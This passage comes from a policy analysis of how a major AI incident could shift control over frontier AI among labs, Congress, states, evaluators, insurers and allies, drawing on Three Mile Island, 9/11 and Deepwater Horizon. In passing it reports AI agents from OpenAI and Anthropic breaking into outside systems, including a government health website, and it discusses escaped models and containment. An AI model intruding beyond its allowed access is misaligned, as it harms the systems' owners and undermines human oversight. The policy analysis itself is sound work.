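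The main argument for centralization in this design is that a single project can set one threshold for pausing without worrying that a less careful company will overtake it. That argument holds only for domestic rivals, because Chinese labs and open-weight developers would still be a few months behind. The project's leaders would therefore feel pressure not to pause for long.

### Consortium or champion

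The IAPS workshop considered a consortium more likely than a single private contractor, by 14% to 9%. With one contractor, officials depend on a single company's staff and on its account of what its models can do. With a consortium, they can check one lab's claims against another's and move work if a lab fails. But a consortium makes decisions more slowly and has disputes over trade secrets that a single company would not have.

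But a consortium can also concentrate control. If four labs that each decide when to train agree to train only together, under one committee, a single decision replaces four independent ones. Belfield proposes a partnership of companies with the United States and its allies that would start with a pilot, grow if the pilot succeeded, and later absorb the remaining projects. It would also end as a single project, but more governments and companies would have a say in it. Belfield argues that this would make it more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one country or by Big Tech.

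Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, which makes it harder for labs to form a consortium on their own. In September, Amodei called for a narrow waiver to let labs coordinate on safety, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers then cited both statements in a suit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

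The labs' legal risk depends on what they agree to do. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*). An agreement on the pace of development is riskier, because a court could treat it as competitors restricting output. Existing legal protections cover such an agreement only in part, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Banks and Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Senators had secured such an exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. It would do little for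 labs that wanted to agree on release dates.

Regulators were sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect leading labs from competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also quotes the Justice Department's antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, offering to meet any lab with a concern. Most experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but would welcome official guidance. One said industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

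While this uncertainty lasts, labs have a reason to want the government involved. The president can offer them a defence against antitrust claims through voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act. A consortium formed after an incident would therefore probably include officials from the start, even if the labs had wanted to run it themselves. Altman reportedly told his staff that an industry standards body would have to form without relying on Washington to lead (Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*).

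### Public ownership

Calls from the left for public ownership have a different aim. In June Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the big AI companies, payable in stock, which would put half of each company into a fund for the American people. The plan would not create a champion because it would treat the companies alike. In Jacobin, *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argued for going further, while *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replied that AI is designed to cheapen labour and that public ownership would not change that.

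Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, wanted the government to take over the two labs if investors abandoned them. Public institutions like the national laboratories would take on the research, supervised by Congress, and would aim for useful and open models instead of AGI. Local or regional bodies would run the data centres like water or power utilities. A champion, by contrast, remains private and keeps its profits, and the state backs it because officials want it to win.

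This proposal concerns a financial collapse, which an AI incident could cause. Lawsuits and departing customers might ruin the lab at fault, and officials who needed its models might rescue it. In the financial crisis of the late 2000s, the government took large stakes in General Motors, Chrysler and the insurer AIG, then sold them once the companies had recovered. A similar rescue would use public money to support the lab that caused the disaster. Unless the government used its shares to change how the lab worked, the result would look more like designation than like the public laboratories Schneier and Sanders have in mind.

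### Seven weeks at the top

Any plan to back the best lab has to account for how often the best model changes. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026 the lead had changed 17 times, and the median lead had lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 held the longest lead in that period, at just over three months.

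A government review takes longer than that. If a leading model had the same chance of losing its place every week, a model that led at the start of a 120-day review, the length of the Super Intelligence Force's, would still lead at the end less than one time in five (0.5^(17/7) ≈ 0.19). Officials would often be choosing a model that had already been overtaken.

Those figures somewhat overstate the rivalry between companies, because they count models, and a lab's new model can overtake its old one. They also come from a market in which every lab can buy chips. If the government gave one lab its rivals' computing power, the turnover might stop. The record is therefore better evidence that officials would struggle to pick a lasting winner on merit than that a lab with state backing would soon lose its lead. When several labs are this close, contracts, security and political connections are likely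 to influence the choice more than small differences in index scores.

### When the leading lab is at fault

Close rivals also make a leading lab that is at fault easier to replace, since dropping it would set the government back only weeks. But in 2026 officials did not drop either of the labs that alarmed them. The Commerce Department fully rescinded its export controls on Anthropic's models by the end of June, less than three weeks after imposing them, while reserving the right to reconsider (Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in on July 21. Within a week, there was a report that the White House had shared with the frontier labs its draft framework for reviewing models (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). OpenAI attended the White House briefing on August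 4 and signed the accord with Trump in September.

These cases did little visible harm, so they are weak evidence of what would happen to a lab whose agents had killed people or stopped a payment network. After a disaster like that, a president would find it hard to defend giving the lab a new contract or buying its shares, at least for some months. However, the lab would still have the engineers who understood the failed model, and officials might keep it on under supervision while giving new work to others. Its competitors might not look much safer either. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models within ten days of OpenAI's admission.

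### Incidents that favour one lab or several

A foreign theft of model weights is the incident most likely to lead officials to designate a single lab, particularly if the thieves broke into several labs but failed at one. Officials would have a public reason to prefer the lab that kept them out, and strict security rules would exclude the others until they caught up. A foreign breakthrough could have the same effect if one American lab were far ahead, as OpenAI was in 2023. With the labs weeks apart, officials would more likely ask several of them to work together, as four of the IAPS participants expected.

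A misalignment accident favours a consortium when the flaw is common to all the labs, because each lab has a reason to share what it knows and none can credibly claim to be the safe choice. If one company's carelessness caused the accident, the government would more likely exclude that company and keep buying from the others.

A large cyberattack would also give a government reason to use several suppliers, because relying on one lab would leave every bank, hospital and power company exposed to the same failure. Officials might still designate one lab if they wanted better defences quickly, and they would most likely choose a company that already had a contract and staff with security clearances.

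## How an incident could spread control out

A government that buys from several labs after an incident helps them survive, but it doesn't give anyone new a say in what they do. Control spreads out only if an independent body, such as a court or an outside auditor, gains the power to deny a lab something it wants.

Dispersal differs from diffusion, in which capable models spread so widely that nobody controls them. A law that requires an auditor's approval before a release disperses control, because the lab and the auditor share the decision. Publishing a model's weights leads to diffusion, because thousands of people can then run the model and none can stop the others.

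### Congress and the veto

Congress is most likely to act after an accident with many victims and an obvious company to blame. The November elections made congressional action more likely. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. A briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

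The incoming Democratic majorities have promised AI legislation but have not settled on a bill. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that Democrats want independent testing of advanced systems and are also working on consumer protection and company liability. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on December 1, has promised comprehensive legislation. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a select committee to consolidate the work, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. In the House, some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a similar panel because it would take issues away from them.

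Schumer tried before, in 2023, when he held nine closed-door forums with technology executives and others. The forums led to a report mostly about funding, and several bipartisan bills later stalled. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, partly blame the secrecy, because the public heard little about why Congress needed to act. The public would need less persuading after a disaster.

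A strong bill would probably fail at the president's signature. Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster, which would take four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat voted yes, it would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

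A disaster might supply those votes. The threat of a veto could still shape the bill, because a president is more likely to sign a law that gives powers to his own appointees than to courts or states. Wiblin suggests starting with measures that already have broad support, such as making labs protect their model weights from theft, and attaching others to bills that Congress has to pass. Committees can also subpoena companies without the president's consent, but that only gets them information, not control over a model.

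### Who would gain power under the main proposals

The FRONTIER Act is the main House bill on catastrophic AI risk. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), a developer's duties would depend on its size and include independent audits and incident reports. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a new under secretary of commerce for AI security could license the organisations that do the assessments. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

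In September, Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has since published her own principles, which include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

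The November policy paper *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) names no author or issuing body. It proposes that several agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Energy Department's laboratories and the health and intelligence agencies, agree on a public scale of AI hazards within six months. Each level would have its own required safeguards, as with nuclear facilities. Federal examiners would work inside the leading labs, with full access to facilities and models, much as they do at large banks. The paper doesn't say whether an examiner could halt a training run. Companies that knowingly hide serious risks in military AI would be liable for the harm.

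Amodei published an outline of his own plan on November 30 (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want an outright ban on superintelligence (TechRadar, *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*). Sanders intends to revive the proposed ban in January.

| Proposal | Main new power | Who would hold it |
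|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Suspend or restrict a company's AI development in an emergency | The commerce secretary |
| Senate draft | Block unsafe models | The federal government |
| Unsigned November framework | Inspect labs from the inside | Federal examiners |
| Amodei's outline | Block models that fail independent tests | The federal government |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Suspend advanced development until safety rules exist | Regulators, with a new Department of Artificial Intelligence |

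The new powers in the table mostly go to the executive branch. The president can fire the commerce secretary and could fire the head of a new department, so these bills could leave control more concentrated. The FRONTIER Act's private assessors and the independent evaluators Amodei wants inside labs would add outside scrutiny, but the government would decide whether to act on what they found.

By December none of these proposals had become law. In September the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a committee hearing, which Obernolte hoped to get in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

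### States

States can act without Trump's signature. A state attorney general can sue a lab under existing consumer protection law soon after an incident that hurts residents. New state laws are probably most likely if an incident causes visible local harm while Congress is deadlocked. In November Democrats raised their number of governorships to 30, gained full control of six more states and won attorney general offices in five, including Texas and Ohio.

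California, New York and Illinois have already passed frontier safety laws. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It doesn't require an outside audit or let officials stop a training run, although Leicht says that a range of state bills provide for independent verification. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere. They might, partly because every other government can read the safety frameworks that labs publish for California.

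The usual threat to state laws is federal preemption, in which Congress overrides them. A House discussion draft from June would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models. Trahan's office said the FRONTIER Act would "federalize" the three states' safety laws. The July bill might therefore have reduced the number of independent bodies with a say, even as it created private assessors. Trahan is now rewriting the bill to override only state laws that are less strict, and Obernolte hasn't signed on to the changes. The states are in a stronger position than they were in the summer because Democrats control both chambers.

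### Outside evaluators

An accident inside a lab favours outside evaluators, because officials and the public have little reason to trust the lab's own account. How much control evaluators gain depends on their rights. Evaluators who can only inspect have no control. Those who can publish without the lab's consent can put pressure on it, and those who can legally block a release share the decision over whether it goes ahead.

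The programme that OpenAI announced on November 16 is near the bottom of that range. Staff from four safety and research organisations became "embedded assessors", two months after Altman had promised outsiders "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it and isn't on a pre-approved list. Such an employee could therefore hardly tell Apollo's assessors that managers might be hiding a problem without OpenAI finding out.

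OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. But a company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it. The external audits in September's White House accord have the same weakness. The FRONTIER Act would make independent review a legal duty, but assessors would still depend on the government for their licenses. If labs also chose and paid them, as companies do with financial auditors, a strict assessor might lose clients.

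### Courts and insurers

An incident like the payments outage would bring lawsuits, but the victims would have to prove that a particular model and its developer's carelessness caused their loss. In October a House Democrat circulated a draft proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

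Insurers could impose conditions before anything goes wrong by inspecting a company, charging it less if it is careful, or refusing to cover it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that this would help most with catastrophic accidents, where the threat of lawsuits is weak. Suppose a lab has $50 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but the lab can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $0.5 billion a year and it has too little reason to spend on safety. An insurer liable for the full amount would charge at least $5 billion a year and cut the price if the lab reduced the risk.

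Few insurers could pay $500 billion either, and insurance can make companies less careful. Trout concludes that the market will not solve this without a legal mandate. He prefers a mandate that would encourage a single specialised insurer, limited to catastrophic risks and ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. It would also bar labs from insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Trout works for an AI underwriting company, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but he also discusses cases in which insurers underpriced risks or encouraged box-ticking. Under such a mandate, an insurer could stop a lab from operating by refusing to cover it, which would give a private body one of the strongest vetoes in any of these proposals.

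### Allies

Allied governments have the strongest reason to seek their own share of control after Washington cuts off their access, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Woodward and Rogoyski think most of them cannot build a frontier model. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, and the cost of the leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, if a country took four years to catch up with today's leaders, the leading models would by then cost 16 to 150 times as much (2⁴ to 3.5⁴).

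Woodward and Rogoyski instead recommend guarantees of access, shared regional capacity, and running open-weight models on domestic computers. The last option is the cheapest, and an allied government can be sure of keeping a model it has downloaded, but criminal groups can download and keep the same model. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models with their safeguards switched off.

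Allies can also set conditions for selling in their markets. Australia announced on November 10 that it would legislate duties for frontier companies operating there and propose a new regulator to enforce them, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The companies would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. On the same day, Australia released its review of the OpenAI agent's intrusion into a government health website. Britain has so far chosen a softer approach. Its testing body, the AI Security Institute, says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to mandate requirements for developers.

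### Leicht's case for splitting authority

Leicht expects officials to keep tightening their control whatever anyone does, so his remedies aim to keep the resulting power from concentrating in one place. He wants civilian agencies to keep a role within the executive branch, since Congress can still follow and correct their work. He also wants Congress to pass at least a minimal law soon, so that officials are more hesitant to act alone. Finally, he wants strong evaluators outside government, to weaken the NSA's claim to unique expertise. Some officials might welcome such evaluators because they would rather not be responsible for every new AI risk.

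His main warning was against waiting for a disaster before passing an AI law, because laws that Congress passes in reaction to a shock have often given more power to the executive. His example is the PATRIOT Act, which Congress hurriedly passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Waiting for a new Congress might produce a better AI law, but he thought too much power would accumulate before that Congress was elected and sworn in. Most of that time has now passed without a law, so if a disaster happened in early 2027, Congress would be legislating in reaction to a shock, as he wanted to avoid.

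There are good reasons to doubt that an early law would have spread control out. The FRONTIER Act, which Leicht considered the best idea in this Congress, would have overridden three states' laws and given the emergency powers to a cabinet secretary. Leicht also places hope in evaluators, but they would need real access from the labs, and judging by OpenAI's programme, labs may give less than they promise. He admits that his remedies would make only a small difference and would not stop a determined government.

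### When governments lose the ability to stop AI

The opposite danger is that no government can restrain AI at all. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still stop frontier development if they later wanted to. Barnett works at MIRI, whose governance team favours a halt. The agreement he has in mind would ban training above a set amount of computing power and move large groups of chips into monitored data centres. States would also restrict research that undermines the limit and inspect one another. The agreement focuses on training because training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a handful can run the finished model.

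Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose this option. He considers four of them reversible, such as lobbying by AI companies; six difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to untracked places; and five almost impossible to reverse, such as better training methods and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Even if a state deleted such a model, it couldn't prove to other states that every copy was gone.

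Better methods matter because a limit on computing power works only while dangerous models need a lot of it. Estimates suggest that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that needs 100,000 chips to train today would need about 1,200 after four years at the slow rate, and fewer than 30 after two years at the fast one, if training took equally long. Barnett sees no reliable way to know in advance when restraint will become impossible, so he wants governments to act early. He recommends tracking chips, keeping chipmaking concentrated in a few places, and offering small customers cloud access instead of their own chips.

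These measures would reduce accountability, since whoever supervised the monitored data centres could decide who gets to build AI. Leicht thinks such a lockdown could last, because AI depends on centralised infrastructure and a government could use advanced AI to police everyone else. Barnett's argument is a reason to doubt this, because although the infrastructure is concentrated today, chips are spreading and research keeps reducing how many a developer needs. A president could end up with firm control of a few American labs but very little control over anyone else.

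### Accountability and containment

Whether spreading control helps or hurts depends largely on whether each body gains the power to block a release or the power to make one. Suppose five bodies each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, and their errors are independent. If all five must approve a release, the chance that the model gets out is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If each has its own copy and can release it alone, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The first figure is too optimistic for real institutions, which would often rely on the same test results. Vetoes can also block safe models. If each body independently had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe model, at least one of the five would block it about 41% of the time.

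People who worry most about concentrated power give more weight to mistakes and abuses that a single authority could hide. Leicht writes that he would tolerate considerably more misuse if more of the world could share in frontier AI. Barnett gives more weight to errors that nobody can undo, most clearly the release of a model's weights. They disagree most about open weights, but both favour outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers, which let more people see what the labs are doing without giving anyone another copy of a model.

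Several bodies could share the power to stop a lab's model without slowing the response to an incident, provided any one of them could act alone. The job of finding copies of an escaped model is harder to share, because someone has to give orders to many cloud providers at once and ask foreign governments to do the same. In the first week, the president would almost certainly do this, even in a country with strong state regulators and independent auditors.

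## What was built after Three Mile Island, 9/11 and Deepwater Horizon

Who gives the orders in the first week of a crisis is a poor guide to who holds power two or three years later. Earlier American disasters are better evidence. The three that come up most often are the partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, and the explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Each involved an industry of private companies, frightened the public and led to new institutions.

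Ortega groups nuclear power, aviation, some biological research and frontier AI as "security-critical" sectors, because the worst events in each could kill thousands of people within months. He argues that the older sectors' incident rules are therefore good templates for AI. Trout worries about an "AI Three Mile Island" that would damage the whole industry's reputation. Similar dangers may be a good reason to copy the rules, but they don't show that control of AI would shift as it did in the older sectors.

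### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a stuck valve let cooling water escape from Three Mile Island's second reactor, and the operators misunderstood what was happening. About half of the core melted, which took years to discover. Very little radiation escaped. Government experts expected the accident to cause about one additional cancer death among people living within 50 miles.

Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, quickly lost the public's trust. *Three Mile Island* (2019), a history by J. Samuel Walker, who was the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), cites a survey in which 60% of respondents called the company's public statements "totally useless". The NRC, the federal agency that licensed reactors, also made a serious mistake. Over the weekend after the accident, its staff feared that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might burn or explode. On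 Sunday the commissioners meeting in Bethesda, Maryland, informally agreed to recommend evacuating everyone within two miles, then dropped the idea that afternoon because the bubble contained no free oxygen and could not burn. The staff had asked outside experts how fast oxygen would build up rather than whether it could build up at all. Officials trying to understand a misbehaving AI model could easily make the same kind of mistake, even with good technical advisers.

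President Jimmy Carter appointed an independent commission two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident. Its chairman was John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, and the White House left out anyone with strong views for or against nuclear power. The Kemeny Commission reported on October 30, 1979, seven months after the accident. It concluded that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without human failures. It blamed shallow training and poor communication at the utility, its parent company and the reactor's manufacturer. It also blamed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which it believed could not keep nuclear plants acceptably safe with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes.

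The president's commission on Three Mile Island recommended replacing the five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss, which would have given the president much more control. Carter's advisers objected that this would politicise regulation and had no support among the key members of Congress. Four of the five NRC commissioners also opposed it, according to the NRC's *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission on the Accident* (1989). Carter instead sent Congress a plan that gave the NRC's chairman more executive authority and the agency's emergency functions. The plan became law in 1980 because Congress did not disapprove it. The Senate passed a bill for a single administrator in 1988, but the House did not act on it.

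The NRC also kept the job of investigating accidents at the plants it regulated. Carter set up an outside oversight committee in March 1980, and the government abolished it after it reported in July 1981. In 1984 Congress asked the NRC to study whether an independent body should investigate accidents instead. The commissioners decided their own staff could do it, so nuclear power never got an equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board.

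Plants kept running under private ownership, but the NRC stopped issuing construction permits and operating licences while it worked out what to change. A proposal for the Kemeny Commission to recommend a moratorium on construction permits narrowly failed to win a majority. Carter supported the NRC's pause and asked the agency to end it within six months. The NRC treated Metropolitan Edison more severely, keeping the undamaged reactor next to the damaged one shut until 1985. This was a far heavier penalty than the company's $155,000 fine, which would have been $725,000 without a legal cap.

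The clearest example of dispersal in the three cases came after Three Mile Island, when state and local governments gained a power to obstruct new reactors that few people had planned to give them. From August 1980 the NRC would not license a new reactor without a satisfactory emergency plan, including for evacuation, but it couldn't force a state or county to help write one. Members of Congress had warned that this would amount to a veto, but the Senate three times narrowly rejected proposals to let the federal government write the plans. Suffolk County, New York, later refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island. The utility had finished the plant at a cost of several billion dollars, but it never entered commercial operation.

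### The industry's own inspectorate

Within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, the chief executives of the nuclear utilities formed a committee. They later founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which began work in January 1980 with a budget of $11 million from the utilities. That March, its chairman, William Lee, told the NRC that the industry had wrongly equated safety with complying with regulation (NRC transcript, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1980). INPO's president was Eugene Wilkinson, the first captain of the navy's first nuclear submarine. He planned regular inspections by teams that would each ideally include an experienced operator on loan from a utility, who would take lessons from other plants back to his own.

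INPO rated plants against its own benchmarks and relied on peer pressure, a method one scholar called "management by embarrassment". It also expected to have financial leverage, since Lee said it would certify which plants could buy insurance covering replacement power after an accident. Trout wants insurers to have a similar private veto over AI labs.

The executives wanted safer plants, but they also wanted to keep the government out of their management. INPO worked alongside a strong regulator. In 1987 the NRC found that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania routinely slept on duty, and shut the plant for two years. INPO then successfully pressed the utility's board to replace the company's top managers. It is hard to know how well peer pressure would have worked without the shutdown.

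### September 11, 2001

Al-Qaeda hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people on September 11, 2001. The government closed American airspace that morning and let airlines resume flights two days later. Within two weeks Congress had given the airlines $5 billion in cash and offered $10 billion in loan guarantees. In return for some of the guarantees, the government took rights to buy shares in the airlines, but it didn't run any airline itself.

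Before 9/11, airlines hired private contractors to screen passengers. On November 19, 2001, President George W. Bush signed a law that created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave it a year to put federal employees at the checkpoints. The Senate had voted 100 to 0 for federal screeners, while House Republicans had wanted to keep contractors under federal supervision. Contractors stayed at five trial airports. Of the three cases, this is the only one in which private companies lost most of a line of work to the state, and it happened within about 14 months after the attacks.

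In making this change, Congress chose both the remedy and the body to apply it long before any inquiry had established what went wrong. The 9/11 Commission did not report until July 2004, 32 months after the law passed. It found that the screening rules of the time had allowed knives with short blades, so better screeners applying the same rules might still have let the hijackers through.

The Department of Homeland Security took longer to create. In October 2001 Bush set up a small Office of Homeland Security inside the White House, and for months he resisted calls for a full department. He changed his mind in June 2002 and signed the law creating the department on November 25. It merged all or part of 22 agencies, with roughly 180,000 employees, including the TSA. The president now had one cabinet secretary responsible for homeland security, but oversight became harder. The 9/11 Commission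 counted 88 committees and subcommittees of Congress that the department's leaders had to answer to. The merger also put FEMA, the disaster relief agency, in a department mainly concerned with terrorism. After FEMA's poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress gave it back some of its independence.

The 9/11 Commission also recommended a national intelligence director with control over the agencies' budgets, because the agencies had failed to share what they knew about the hijackers. The Defense Department, which controlled most of the intelligence budget and included the NSA, did not want to lose authority to a new official, and its allies in the House held up the bill. The law of December 17, 2004, created the Director of National Intelligence with weaker powers than the commission had wanted, and the NSA stayed in the Defense Department. Twenty-two years later, the director leads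 the Super Intelligence Force, a task Congress did not have in mind when it wrote the law.

### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, gas from a BP well called Macondo reached the Deepwater Horizon and exploded, killing 11 workers. The well leaked oil into the Gulf for 87 days. The Coast Guard directed the response, but the oil companies owned the equipment and employed the engineers who knew how to close a well a mile under water. When reporters asked why the government did not push BP aside, Admiral Thad Allen, who led the response, replied that he would have nothing to replace it with. A government facing a runaway AI model would probably depend on the lab that built it in the same way.

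At the end of May, weeks after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, President Barack Obama's Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months, which halted work on 33 exploratory wells. Companies that served the rigs sued, and on June 22 a federal judge in New Orleans, Martin Feldman, blocked the moratorium as arbitrary. The department had implied that outside engineers supported the moratorium, but they had reviewed only the department's safety proposals.

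The defeat in court had limited effect. The department issued a new moratorium on July 12 and lifted it in October, but approved no drilling of the suspended kind until February 28, 2011, after Feldman had ordered it to decide on stalled applications. Companies therefore waited about nine months from the first moratorium order, although a formal ban was in force for well under half a year. This supports Leicht's prediction that slow approvals can work as a veto, and it happened even though the applicants were winning in court.

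Obama also got money from BP through informal pressure. Federal law capped a company's liability for economic damage from a spill at $75 million unless it had been grossly negligent or had broken safety rules. After a White House meeting in June 2010, BP agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims.

The regulator shared the blame for Deepwater Horizon. The Interior Department's Minerals Management Service sold drilling leases, collected billions of dollars a year in royalties and enforced safety rules, so it had a reason to go easy on the companies that paid them. On May 19, 2010, 29 days after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency split into three bodies, for leasing, safety and revenue. The split was complete on October 1, 2011. Congress never passed a major law on drilling safety, so the split rested on a secretary's order, which a later secretary could change.

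In January 2011 a presidential commission traced the blowout to management failures at BP and its two main contractors, Halliburton and Transocean, and thought the causes were common to the whole industry. It recommended an industry safety institute modelled on INPO, and warned against basing it in the American Petroleum Institute because that group lobbies for oil companies. But the American Petroleum Institute set one up within its own organisation in March 2011.

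BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter and paid more than $20 billion in penalties and damages. The government refused it new federal contracts from November 2012 to March 2014, but BP kept producing oil in the Gulf throughout.

### The cases compared

The times below are in whole months, from the disaster to the law or order that created each body. For INPO and the oil industry's institute, which are private, they run until each began work.

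| Disaster | Cause blamed | Body empowered | Months from event to new body | Did private firms keep operating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Poor training and management, and a weak regulator | INPO, alongside a stronger NRC chairman | 9 | Yes, with a pause in new licences |
| 9/11 | Al-Qaeda, and weak checkpoints | TSA | 2 | Airlines did, while most screening contractors lost the work |
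| 9/11 | Al-Qaeda, and scattered agencies | Department of Homeland Security | 14 | Yes |
| 9/11 | Al-Qaeda, and agencies that did not share information | Director of National Intelligence | 39 | Yes |
| Deepwater Horizon | BP and its contractors, and a conflicted regulator | Three successors to the Minerals Management Service | 1 (17 until the split was complete) | Yes, after a pause in deepwater drilling |
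| Deepwater Horizon | Careless practices across the industry | Center for Offshore Safety, run by the industry | 10 | Yes |

After 9/11, officials blamed an enemy and created new security bodies in the executive branch. After Three Mile Island and Deepwater Horizon, they blamed companies and regulators and reorganised the regulators, while the industries set up their own inspectorates. This fits the idea that attacks strengthen security agencies and accidents strengthen regulators, but only one of the three cases was an attack. Hostility towards al-Qaeda also does not explain which bodies Congress created. It created the TSA in response to complaints about checkpoints, and the intelligence director in response to complaints about the agencies. Having an enemy to blame mainly made it possible to pass large changes quickly.

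Interior Secretary Ken Salazar split the Minerals Management Service because its duties conflicted, while Congress merged agencies into the Department of Homeland Security because their work was scattered. A split may not be enough to change a regulator's habits. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Five years later, the Kemeny Commission found that the NRC still sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

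The same conflict could arise if the government took shares in AI labs. Blocking a release would then cost the public money, much as a strict inspector at the Minerals Management Service could reduce royalties.

No government took over a power company, an airline or an oil company in these cases. Officials instead stopped whole industries temporarily, grounding flights for two days and holding up drilling for most of a year. That is some evidence against nationalization after an AI incident, but three cases are too few to rule it out. If the chance of a takeover after a major disaster were 50%, there would still be a one-in-eight chance (0.5³) of seeing none after three disasters.

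How long the new bodies lasted seems to depend partly on who created them. The three that Congress created after 9/11 still exist, while Carter's oversight committee, created by presidential order, lasted less than two years. President Joe Biden also used an order to create the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, five months after the discovery that Russian spies had reached government networks through software from the company SolarWinds. The board resembled the aviation investigators but could not compel evidence. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were studying a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. An AI investigator created by executive order might not survive a change of president either.

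### Incidents that changed little

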